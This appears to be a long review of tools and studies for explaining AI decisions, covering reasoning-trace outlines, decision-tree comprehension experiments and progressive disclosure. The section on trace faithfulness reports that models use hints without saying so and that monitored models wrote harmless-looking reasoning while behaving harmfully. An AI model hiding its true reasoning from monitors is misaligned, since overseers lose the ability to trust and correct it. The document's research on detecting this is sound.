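  - Correction: rereads the wording of the problem
  - Try alternative: solves 50 + 15 + 30 + M = 100
- Final answer: states with confidence that the answer is $5

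The outline lets a reader see at once, without scrolling through the raw text, that the model had its answer by the end of the second phase and spent the rest of its reasoning checking it.

ReTrace can draw the outline as a treemap or a timeline. The treemap fills the screen with four coloured blocks, one for each phase. Clicking a block reveals its subphases, and clicking a subphase reveals the original lines. The blocks start out the same size, so a three-line phase looks as important as a 300-line one. The timeline runs from left to right and makes each phase's length proportional to its number of steps, which can make a short but important phase very narrow. Felder and colleagues also tested a node-link diagram with four experts but dropped it because crossing lines made dense traces harder to follow.

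### What the ReTrace study found

The study had 18 participants, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. Each participant used plain text, the treemap and the timeline, with a different problem each time: the clips question, the history question and a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The order varied between participants. They answered nine questions for each trace, with no time limit.

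In this table, all figures except the two counts are medians, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from plain text.

| | Plain text | Treemap | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.60 | 0.30* | 0.30 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
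| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5* | 15.0 |
| Ease (1 to 7, higher is better) | 4 | 5 | 6* |

Participants also rated their own success significantly higher with the treemap than with plain text. They gave the two visual displays a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10, significantly higher than the 4 they gave plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring the new displays, or that the clicking cancelled out any time saved on reading.

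The largest difference was in estimating how much of the trace was checking. It was also the least surprising, because both visual displays showed the share directly and participants only had to read it off. People who read the plain text were typically off by about 15 points, which means they had a poor sense of where the model's effort went.

The participants' summaries are harder to interpret. Felder and colleagues give no p-value for the difference, and the visual displays already contained a one-sentence summary of each phase. A participant could write a good account of the model's strategy by paraphrasing four sentences from Gemini. That would show that the display is easy to use, but not necessarily that the participant understood the trace any better.

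People did worse with the timeline than with plain text at finding the step where the model became confident. The question itself may be part of the reason. Four people using the visual displays chose a point in the initial solution, much earlier than the expected answer. One participant said that in all three tasks the model had solved the problem by the end of that phase, which is a reasonable conclusion from the outline.

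The study can't show which display best helps people judge whether the model's answer was right, which is the question that matters most for over-trust. Nearly everyone judged correctly with plain text, so there was no room for improvement. The problems were easy enough that participants could work out the answers themselves and ignore the reasoning. A better test would use problems that people can't solve alone, with mistakes in the traces for them to find.

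### A tree of premises with error flags

ReTrace groups consecutive lines, but a step on line 80 may depend on something from line 12. ReasonDiag, built by Chen and colleagues, links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. It splits the trace into sentences and has a language model pick out the ones that make a checkable claim, excluding remarks such as "This seems reasonable". The model then identifies each checkable sentence's premises among the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues call the result a premise tree, though one premise can support several conclusions.

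The system then checks factual claims by searching the web, and flags any claim for which the evidence is negative, conflicting or missing. It checks logical steps by translating the premises and the conclusion into formulas and having a solver, a program for checking logic, test whether the conclusion follows.

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble telescope and 2025. It writes that Hubble launched in 1992 instead of 1990, and subtracts to get 33. The web search should catch the wrong year. The subtraction itself is correct, so the display colours that step green, but outlines it in red because it depends on an error. A reader who starts from the wrong answer can follow the red lines back to the year.

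The flags are the weak point. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which a pool of ten annotators had marked for errors. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that get a flag.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5, asked whether each sentence is wrong | 0.432 | 0.658 |

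On average, about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were false alarms. Some traces were much worse, including one with 154 checkable sentences where precision was 0.05, or roughly 20 flags for every real error. Some false alarms occur because the solver rejects any step with an unstated assumption, and people often leave assumptions unstated. Mistakes also spread through the tree. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the system had wrongly flagged an earlier step and then flagged steps that depended on it.

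Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to find more errors. They argue that a missed error forces the reader to search the whole trace again, whereas a false alarm only requires checking one step. That is reasonable when the reader can check the step, but someone who can't tell whether a flag is right may lose confidence in sound reasoning or learn to ignore the flags.

In interviews, 16 people used ReasonDiag on two traces. One, a mathematics undergraduate, examined a 97-step calculation. She filtered the display to show only the final answer, saw its red outline and followed the links back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. Another participant, looking at a baseball question, noticed that the model first gave a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, with no new evidence.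 The link between the two steps made the change easy to see.

Participants rated the system 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. They rated the clarity of the overview's error patterns lower, at 5.44, and some found dense links impossible to untangle. Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag works better than plain text, but the interviews had no plain-text condition, and the results are ratings and case studies rather than counts of errors found. The interviews show that people can use the tree to find a mistake, but not how much it helps them.

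### Strategy and execution

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) separates a model's strategy from its execution. The upper level of the outline contains strategic moves, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result, or abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point. Opening a move shows the lower level, where the model recalls a fact, performs a calculation or states an interim result. In Betty's case, "check the answer with algebra" would be strategy, and "50 + 15 + 30 + M = 100, so M = 5" would be execution.

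To build the outline, ReasoningLens first cuts the trace at words that often signal a change of direction, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". A language model then groups neighbouring pieces into strategic moves, gives each move a type, and links the moves. These links can point backwards, whereas ReTrace arranges its phases in a fixed sequence.

One example is a trace about the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The outline reduces its 32 passages to eight nodes. The model breaks down the problem, reaches an interim answer, checks it, and backtracks to a new approach before settling on 1/4. A reader who wants to know why the model abandoned its first attempt can go straight to the backtracking link.

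Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 130 traces, using five language models to build the outlines. They matched nodes to those in the reference outlines that covered roughly the same passages. On average, 75% of the matched nodes had the right type, with a range from 71% to 80%. These figures exclude unmatched nodes. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference outlines, which people then reviewed, so the results partly measure how well one language model agrees with another.

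ReasoningLens also looks for errors. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its best model for this, 85% of the errors it reported were real, and it found 80% of those present. These figures aren't comparable with ReasonDiag's much lower ones because the tests differed. ReasoningLens was tested on errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in otherwise clean traces, whereas ReasonDiag had to find, sentence by sentence, mistakes that models had made on their own. Even with planted errors, ReasoningLens missed more than half of the logical ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the outlines help people.

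Other systems draw reasoning as a branching outline or a diagram, including Hippo, iGraph and Graphionale, which come up in later sections.

### When the outline misreports the trace

An outline can misrepresent the trace it summarizes, and the wallet example does so in a small way. Gemini labelled two passages "Correction", which in ReTrace's scheme means fixing an assumption or a calculation, but the model had only repeated its sums and reread the question. Someone who read only the labels would wrongly think that the first answer had contained mistakes. In its summary of that phase, Gemini also wrote that the model "rigorously verified" its answer, but "rigorously" is Gemini's opinion.

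If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in the ReasoningLens test, an outline with eight nodes will have two wrong labels on average. Conklin and North warn that automatic grouping can also hide a contradiction by replacing several conflicting claims with one fluent statement. That would remove the kind of passage that one of Chen and colleagues' users looked for.

Felder and colleagues didn't measure how often ReTrace's labels and summaries were wrong. Readers can check any summary they doubt by following a link to the original lines, but this safeguard only helps those who open the lines, which an outline is meant to make unnecessary.

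Most commercial chatbots lack even that safeguard, because the company shows the summary and withholds the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries, and that one summary of a solution to a competition maths problem covered only how to format the answer. Both the summary and an outline made from it could misreport the reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that ReasonDiag can work on summaries with dozens of steps, though in less detail, but its flags then apply to the summarizer's sentences, so a missing premise might be a gap in the reasoning or something the summarizer left out.

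### When the trace misreports the computation

Even a perfect outline of a complete trace explains the decision only as well as the trace does. The standard way to test this is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version:

1. Find open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
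3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

The score is the percentage of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. If the model switched on 80 questions and acknowledged the hint in 20 of them, its score would be 25%. The hints are wrong so that a switch is good evidence that the hint caused it, and the questions are open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance. Another language model judges whether a trace acknowledges the hint.

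Suppose someone adds a note to the wallet problem that gives the answer as $20, and the model switches to $20. Its trace might now include the false step that the grandparents also give $15, so that Betty has $80 and needs $20 more. ReTrace would produce the same neat phases as before, and ReasonDiag might correctly flag the grandparents' gift as an error. The outline would match the trace, but the reader would wrongly conclude that the model had misread "twice as much", when it had copied the answer from the note.

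Sometimes the reasoning trace contains no false step to flag. In the case that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats as typical, the final answer changes to match the hint while the trace stays almost the same.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Du and colleagues (September 2026) review evidence that models frequently use hints without mentioning them. They also cite work showing that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. This casts doubt on the checking that makes up a large share of DeepSeek-R1's traces. If the answer was already fixed, the text may read like verification, but no result of the check would have changed the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that in nine of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on competition maths problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The derivation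 may still be sound, but it is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites cases in which models ignored their own reasoning when answering or silently corrected mistakes in it. More worryingly, models trained with a monitor reading their reasoning have written harmless-looking traces while behaving harmfully. Outlining such a trace would make it quicker to read and probably more convincing.

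These tests can't give a single figure for how far to trust reasoning traces. A hint test covers only one planted hint, and only the cases where that hint changed the model's answer. A model that always mentions a hint in the prompt might still leave out a bias from its training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes a related objection, that researchers have to design each such test for a particular task or shortcut. It proposes instead to measure how much information reaches the answer through the trace.

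In favour of traces, Du and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model can probably work out Betty's $5 without writing anything down, so its trace may play little part in reaching the answer. It is much less likely to complete a 97-step calculation without written steps, because later steps depend on the intermediate figures. Outlines may therefore be most trustworthy for long, difficult problems, which are also the ones where readers most need them. The ReTrace study used easy problems, which are the least favourable case for traces.

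None of the three systems checks whether its traces are faithful. ReasonDiag comes closest, but it tests whether the steps are true and follow from one another, not whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues write that their outlines help people understand a model's "internal logic", but their benchmark compares the outlines only with labels on the text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning should test whether they represent the model's decision process and publish the result. It also reports some success in training models so that the important steps in a trace affect the answer.

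## How much of a tree a person can attend to

People take in an explanation a little at a time, whether it is a decision tree, a hierarchy of words or an outline of a reasoning trace. Focal attention covers the small part of a display that a person is taking in at one moment, such as one question and its two branches. Working memory holds what they need to remember while they look elsewhere. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that it is closer to four when people can't rehearse the items or group them.

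Grouping makes a large difference to how much a person can remember. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as the names of three American agencies.

Following a path takes little working memory. To find Ana's answer in the loan tree, a reader checks her income, takes the branch for higher incomes and can then forget the income question, because their place on the page records the answer. Cowan's limit of four items therefore doesn't mean that a reader can follow only four questions. Explaining the answer is harder, because the reader has to keep all the conditions on the path in mind at once. Ana's path has only two, but a ProtoTree path has about eight. Even a single TREPAN question can strain memory, since "at least two of these three conditions"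 requires a running count.

Reading a whole tree is harder still. A manager who wants to know who gets refused a loan has to remember four conditions, because the loan tree has two refusal leaves with two conditions each. If the tree had one more level of questions and half its leaves were refusals, it would have four refusal leaves with three conditions each, or twelve conditions to remember.

### The fisheye view

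In 1986, George Furnas proposed a way to choose which parts of a large structure to show on a small screen. He called the result a fisheye view, after the lens that enlarges the centre of a scene and shrinks the edges. Each node x gets a score that depends on the node y that the reader is focusing on:

interest(x, y) = importance(x) − distance(x, y)

The display keeps every node that scores at or above a chosen cut-off. In a tree, a simple measure of importance is minus the number of steps from the root. With the focus on Ana's leaf, the loan tree gives:

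| Node | Importance | Distance from Ana's leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's leaf (refuse) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Missed payments question | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Income question (root) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Leaf for two or fewer missed payments (approve) | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Savings question | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| The two savings leaves | −2 | 4 | −6 |

A cut-off of −2 leaves exactly Ana's path. A cut-off can isolate the path in any tree, because each step from the root towards the focus loses a point for importance but gains one for closeness, while a step off the path loses a point for both. In a balanced tree with ten levels of questions, such a cut-off would show 11 of the 2,047 nodes, and lowering it by two points would show 21.

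Lowering the cut-off to −4 in the loan tree adds the leaf that Ana would have reached with fewer missed payments, which helps answer "Why not?" It also adds the savings question, but the leaves below that question only appear at −6, so a reader of the smaller views can't see that Ana would have been approved on a lower income with £10,000 saved. The fisheye view suits someone asking about one decision, but an auditor looking for odd rules needs the rest of the tree.

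### What slows readers down

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested which properties of a tree make it hard to use. Their 69 participants were researchers, university staff and students in computing, of whom 52 finished the whole survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. There were four timed tasks:

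| Task | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain which facts would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Discover an unusual property within a class, such as flightlessness in birds | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The depth of the deepest leaf a person needed to answer the question mattered most. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions about trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches at each node. In the classification task, questions that needed a deeper leaf took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them significantly harder in 16. More leaves slowed people down only when the question wasn't trivial. When the answer was near the root, the rest of the tree hardly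 mattered, as one would expect if people attend only to the path to the answer.

Depth also slowed people in the explanation task, but that task required one click for each condition, so deeper paths would take longer anyway. Classification is the better test because it took a single click at any depth. Depth did not affect classification accuracy, even though some leaves were seven questions down. This supports the view that people can follow paths with more than four questions.

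The results changed when people judged whole trees. Their average difficulty ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only at 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Over 90% found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. People showed no clear preference between two nine-leaf trees of different depths. These correlations come from only 11 trees, all fairly small.

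A sensible size limit therefore depends on what the reader is doing. TREPAN's limit of 15 questions allows 16 leaves, more than any tree in this survey. The longest path in such a tree could have as few as four questions or as many as 15. The length of Ana's own path matters more to her than the total, but the manager has to deal with every leaf.

Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the root. Everyone answers two questions in the loan tree. A lopsided tree with four leaves could settle 70% of cases with one question, 15% with two and 15% with three, for an average of 1.45. In the same survey, negated statements slowed people down and caused more errors, and they had a larger effect than depth, leaves or branches. "Two or fewer missed payments" is therefore probably better than "not more than two".

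*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a model that predicts from a tree's characteristics how well people will understand it. The researchers trained the model after experiments in which people used trees to spot suspected cancer. Using it to choose trees for a second subject, Crohn's disease, significantly improved people's understanding and their classifications.

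Even Piltaver and colleagues' participants had trouble with the harder tasks. Data mining experts got 89% of the discovery questions right and students got 64%, though nearly all the students had presumably studied decision trees in a course. Bank customers would probably find these questions harder.

### Tables and lists of rules

A tree isn't the only way to lay out a set of decisions. The loan tree's rules also fit in a table:

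| Income at least £40,000? | Savings at least £10,000? | More than two missed payments? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | Approve |
| No | No | Either | Refuse |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Either | No | Approve |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with trees and if-then rules in credit scoring. Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 51 participants were all non-experts and that tables did significantly better than the other formats.

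One possible reason is that each fact has its own column, so readers can start with whichever fact they like. The comparison doesn't test this reason separately, and the result may not hold for other people or larger problems. Piltaver and colleagues point out that the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and that only two answers were possible. A full table for ten yes-or-no questions would need 1,024 rows unless some could be merged. Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier study of games in which people preferred trees to tables.

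Narayanan and colleagues studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They recruited 600 people online for six experiments and kept the roughly 452 who did well enough on practice questions and answered in a reasonable time. Each person saw rules about an alien's food preferences or medical treatment, some facts about the alien, and a recommendation. They then had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The experiments used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

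The researchers varied the rules and estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in a conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Spelling out a concept in the rule instead of defining it separately | −15.3 | −11.8 |

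Going from two lines to ten would therefore add about half a minute. The effects of extra terms, and of repetition in the medical version, weren't significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy changed little overall. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down.

The last row is surprising because grouping is supposed to help memory. For loans, it suggests that "more than two missed payments" is better than a separate definition of "unreliable payer" that the reader has to look up. But each alien had its own rules, so participants had to learn each definition for a single use. A loan officer who uses the term "unreliable payer" every day already knows what it means and might well read the shorter rule faster.

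A reader may also have to scan many lines of a decision set to find the rule that applies, whereas in a tree they can follow the branches to it. The effort added by an extra line is therefore a poor guide to the effort added by an extra leaf.

### Counting the steps

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people work by hand through a decision tree, a logistic regression model (which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability), and a tiny neural network with three units in its hidden layer. Participants worked out each model's answer for one input, then predicted its answer after a small change to that input. For logistic regression and the neural network, they had a worksheet to fill in for the first answer, but it had no blanks for recalculating the second.

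Of 1,000 participants, 930 passed a check on basic addition and reported that they had really tried. They did best with the trees:

| | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half of each set of answers right. After the change, people working with the neural network did no better than chance, and some had spent more than 30 minutes working through it the first time. Trees have an advantage partly because they only require comparing numbers, while the other two models require multiplying decimals. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants misunderstood the tasks for those two models.

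To put all three models on one scale, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. A tree needs three operations for each question on the path and two at the leaf, so Ana's path takes eight, a path of five questions takes 17 and a path of ten takes 32. Branches the case doesn't reach add nothing. People took longer as the count rose. They also became clearly less accurate with trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend with the other models, perhaps because their counts varied less.

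Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. A tree would need a path of around 33 questions to reach that number. But only the neural networks in their study needed that many operations, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

In Slack's study, about 23% of the first answers for trees were wrong, compared with 2.4% in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task. Piltaver's participants had technical backgrounds and were sorting familiar animals, while Slack's were members of the public who had to compare numbers such as −80 and −64 for inputs called "a" and "b", sometimes over ten or more questions. A tree's size alone is a poor guide to how often people will misread it.

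### Questions about familiar things

Piltaver and colleagues also showed people two versions of the same small tree, one with real names and one with meaningless names. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference for real names was 1.54, not far below the 1.92 for a tree with four leaves over one with ten.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tried to build familiarity into the tree itself. They modified TREPAN to favour questions about general concepts, on the assumption that people know these better than specialised ones. Their version uses an ontology, a formal map of a subject that places narrower concepts under broader ones. It multiplies a question's information gain, which measures how well the question separates the network's answers, by a factor for generality:

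adjusted gain = information gain × log(n) / log(N)

Here, n is the number of concepts at or below the one in the question, and N is the number in the whole ontology. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has an n of 2, counting itself and an empty concept that sits below everything, which gives it a factor of 0.27. "Gender" has an n of 4, because "male" and "female" also come under it, and its factor is 0.54. A question about gender would be chosen over one about loan applicants unless the latter separated the answers about twice as well.

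The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Each participant used trees about either loans or heart disease, and each tree contained up to 30 questions.

| Task | Correct, ordinary TREPAN | Correct, with ontology | Time, ordinary TREPAN | Time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Check a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
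| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

The ontology trees were also slightly simpler, but the advantage in the first two tasks remained after the researchers controlled for this. People were slower and made more errors with larger trees, whichever method produced them. Fidelity barely fell, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

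The small loan tree shows what can go wrong with the new method. It chose gender as the first feature because the ontology treated gender as a general concept. Credit history and education couldn't appear in the tree because nobody had put them in the ontology. The ordinary tree gave different reasons for the same network's decisions. Since the two methods have almost identical fidelity, we can't tell from fidelity which reasons are closer to the truth. If Ana wanted to know whether the bank's network discriminated against women, a tree that favours gender because the concept is easy to understand could seriously mislead her.

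The experiment also doesn't establish that generality caused the improvement. The two methods selected different features, and some may simply have been easier to reason about.

### When more explanation helps

Most of these results favour short explanations, but *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) found that people can learn more from long ones. The study's music recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using the votes of 100 decision trees.

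Seventeen people without a background in computer science each got one of four versions of the explanation. The versions differed in soundness (how truthful each part is) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers). All four listed every song feature the system could use.

| Version | Explanation of each song | Explanation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Four of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a flowchart of the whole process |
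| Medium on both | One surrogate tree | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
| High soundness, low completeness | Four of the 100 trees | Five similar listeners |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A surrogate tree with one question | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, the flowchart |

Participants listened to up to eight songs and explained why they thought the system had chosen each one. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from participants who used the fullest version. Most people who used the medium version scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to strike the best balance.

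Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People given the two most complete versions also found the explanations more worth the effort of reading. Those who saw four trees for each song expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, and they looked at other parts of the explanation less. Scores were among the worst when the four trees came without the flowchart.

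The scoring partly explains why the medium version did badly. The system used 100 trees to choose songs, so "a single path through a decision tree" counted as a wrong description of how it chose them. But the medium version showed people only one tree, so someone who read it perfectly could easily give that answer. The low scores are therefore partly evidence against simplifying the system, and only weak evidence about how much people can take in.

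It is also unsurprising that people who see a flowchart of the process describe the process better. The result for song features is more persuasive, because everyone had the same list of features and people with the most complete versions still made fewer false claims about them, averaging 4.6 against 6.3 for the others. But each group had only four or five people, so a few unusually attentive participants could have produced any of these differences.

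The case for brevity is strongest when someone needs to use a display quickly and it contains everything they need. Kulesza's participants instead spent up to two hours learning about a system, and the shorter versions left out things they needed to know. More detail can also have a drawback that their scores don't measure. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study of medical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much.

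A display can also be kept brief by hiding parts of a tree temporarily. A fisheye view hides the savings branch from Ana until she lowers the cut-off, which is a form of progressive disclosure. If the bank has replaced 100 trees with one surrogate, however, changing the display settings will not bring back the original trees.

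## Drilling down from summary to detail

When a display hides part of a tree, the reader needs a way to reveal it. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave designers a rule for this: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He printed it ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. The rule comes from experience of building displays rather than from an experiment, and Shneiderman calls it only a starting point.

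He had in mind collections of all kinds, including maps, film databases and medical records. Someone reading a tree that explains a decision needs about seven operations, and each depends on something in the underlying data:

| Operation | Example with the loan tree | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | See the overall shape before any details | Something that sums up each branch |
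| Open | Click the savings question to see its two leaves | Links from each node to its children |
| Close | Replace a question and its leaves with one node | Something to show in their place |
| Filter | Show only the leaves that refuse | Labels or numbers on each node |
| Follow a branch | Go from Ana's leaf up to the income question, or back down | Links to parents as well as children |
| Compare branches | Find where Ana's path leaves an approved applicant's path | Conditions on the same features |
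| Edit | Lower the income threshold to £35,000 | A connection back to the system that decides |

Software can easily let readers follow a branch, as MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands did in the 1970s. Closing a branch is harder because something has to stand in for the hidden detail. An outline of a reasoning trace can show a written summary in place of the hidden lines, and a hierarchy of words has a score for each group. But the upper nodes of a decision tree contain only questions. "Is yearly income at least £40,000?" doesn't summarize who gets a loan, so the software has to work out an answer to show at that node.

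### Closing the branches of a surrogate tree

*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents an interface for surrogate trees that offers most of these operations. The interface draws each node as a pie chart. Its size shows how many cases reach the node, and its slices show how those cases divide between the possible answers. Pointing at a node brings up its rule and fidelity, and clicking it closes the branch. A table next to the tree has a row for each leaf and a column for each feature, which makes it easier to compare rules from distant branches.

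Closing a branch in this interface hides detail and also changes the tree's answers, because the node becomes a leaf. Suppose a manager closes the question about missed payments. Of the 100 applicants in the earlier example, 60 reach that question, and the network approves 40 of them. If the new leaf takes the more common answer, it approves all 60. The tree's fidelity then drops from 95% to 80%, and the tree approves Ana, whom both the network and the full tree refuse.

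Di Castro and Bertini deal with this by putting two bars above the tree, one for its fidelity and one for the share of the original tree still showing. Both update with every click. The reader can also choose a level of fidelity with a slider, and the program cuts the tree to match.

For a neural network trained on credit-risk data, the trade-off looked like this:

| Nodes in the tree | Fidelity |
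|---|---|
| 325 | 100% |
| 203 | 97.7% |
| 101 | 94.2% |

Removing over two thirds of the nodes lowers fidelity by only about six points. But even the smallest of these trees has about 50 questions, more than three times TREPAN's limit. The perfect score at the top probably means the program measured fidelity on the same cases it used to fit the tree, since a tree that keeps growing can memorise them.

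Five people with long experience of machine learning tried the interface. They first practised on a small data set about flowers and answered every question about the rules correctly. They then explored the credit data for as long as they liked and described the model. Two of them spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how features related to the model's answers. The study, which Di Castro and Bertini call preliminary, shows that experts can read the display. But it didn't compare the display with any other, and Di Castro and Bertini don't report whether the conclusions about the credit model were correct.

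### What people expect from detail

People often say they want to see how a system works, but may like it less once they do. Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied this in *Progressive Disclosure* with the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It uses a simple model that adds up weights for 600 words. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, from green for positive to red for negative.

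The 74 participants first watched animations of both versions with filler Latin text. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, against 4.24 for the gauge alone. Then they used both versions to write about an emotional experience from the past week. Afterwards, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone, and they trusted the two about equally.

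Some of those who chose the gauge found the colours distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others had seen mistakes, including one person who had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the E-meter had marked as unimportant. Both versions used the same model, which processed only single words, but nearly a quarter of the people who preferred the gauge thought it took the whole context into account.

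These people liked the gauge partly because it hid the model's mistakes. The model's ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so anyone who noticed mistakes in the coloured words had good reason to trust the model less.

Detail can also make people doubt a correct result. In a second study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Half saw the coloured words as they typed, and half saw them only after finishing and clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several were puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative, though research links frequent use of it to low mood. Four thought the gauge contradicted the colours, because they assumed the rating was a simple ratio of positive to negative words. One of them saw more green words than red in a passage with a negative rating, then worked out that "upset" must carry more weight than the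 others.

Springer and Whittaker therefore advise revealing an explanation in stages, with each press of the button adding more:

1. The rating appears alone.
2. A sentence explains that it comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. The few words that contributed most light up.
4. The remaining words light up.
5. Further presses explain where the data came from or how the model works.

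The idea came partly from a student who saw the coloured words, tried to press the button again and was disappointed that nothing more appeared. The student wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Designers had used progressive disclosure since the early word processors, which hid advanced controls so that beginners made fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker hope that using it for explanations will let most people keep a simple working idea of the system while those who care more can get more detail.

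They didn't test the five stages. One of their arguments for starting with a simple explanation is that it hides possible errors. Hiding errors may help people accept a mood gauge, but it would be a poor reason to hide the details of a loan decision, because the applicant needs to find the errors.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of staging. Ten people worked through three kinds of explanatory chart one at a time, and another ten generated and analysed all three together. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and the people who saw one chart at a time couldn't choose when to go deeper. Experts tended to be more critical than novices of how complete and detailed the charts were, which fits the idea that one fixed level of detail won't suit everyone.

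### Hippo: a reasoning trace that people can edit

Editing a surrogate tree has no effect on the network, but a language model can read an edited version of its own reasoning. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a system called Hippo that uses this. It works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning about the user's question.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts the text into topics and subtopics, which become the nodes of a tree.
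3. GPT-4o marks the passages where the user could clear something up, and Hippo drops any question that nearly repeats an earlier one.
4. The tree grows on the screen. When it reaches a marked passage, it stops until the user answers or skips the question.
5. The user can add, rewrite, regenerate or delete nodes.
6. The edited text goes back to DeepSeek-R1 in place of its original reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

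For example, a user might ask where to travel during spring break. The model's reasoning includes a question about the user's budget, followed by a decision to include some cheap options. Hippo pauses there, and the user can type in a budget. The program fetches the reasoning before dividing it up, so the pause seems to stop only the tree, not the model. An early version paused at every node, which demanded too much attention.

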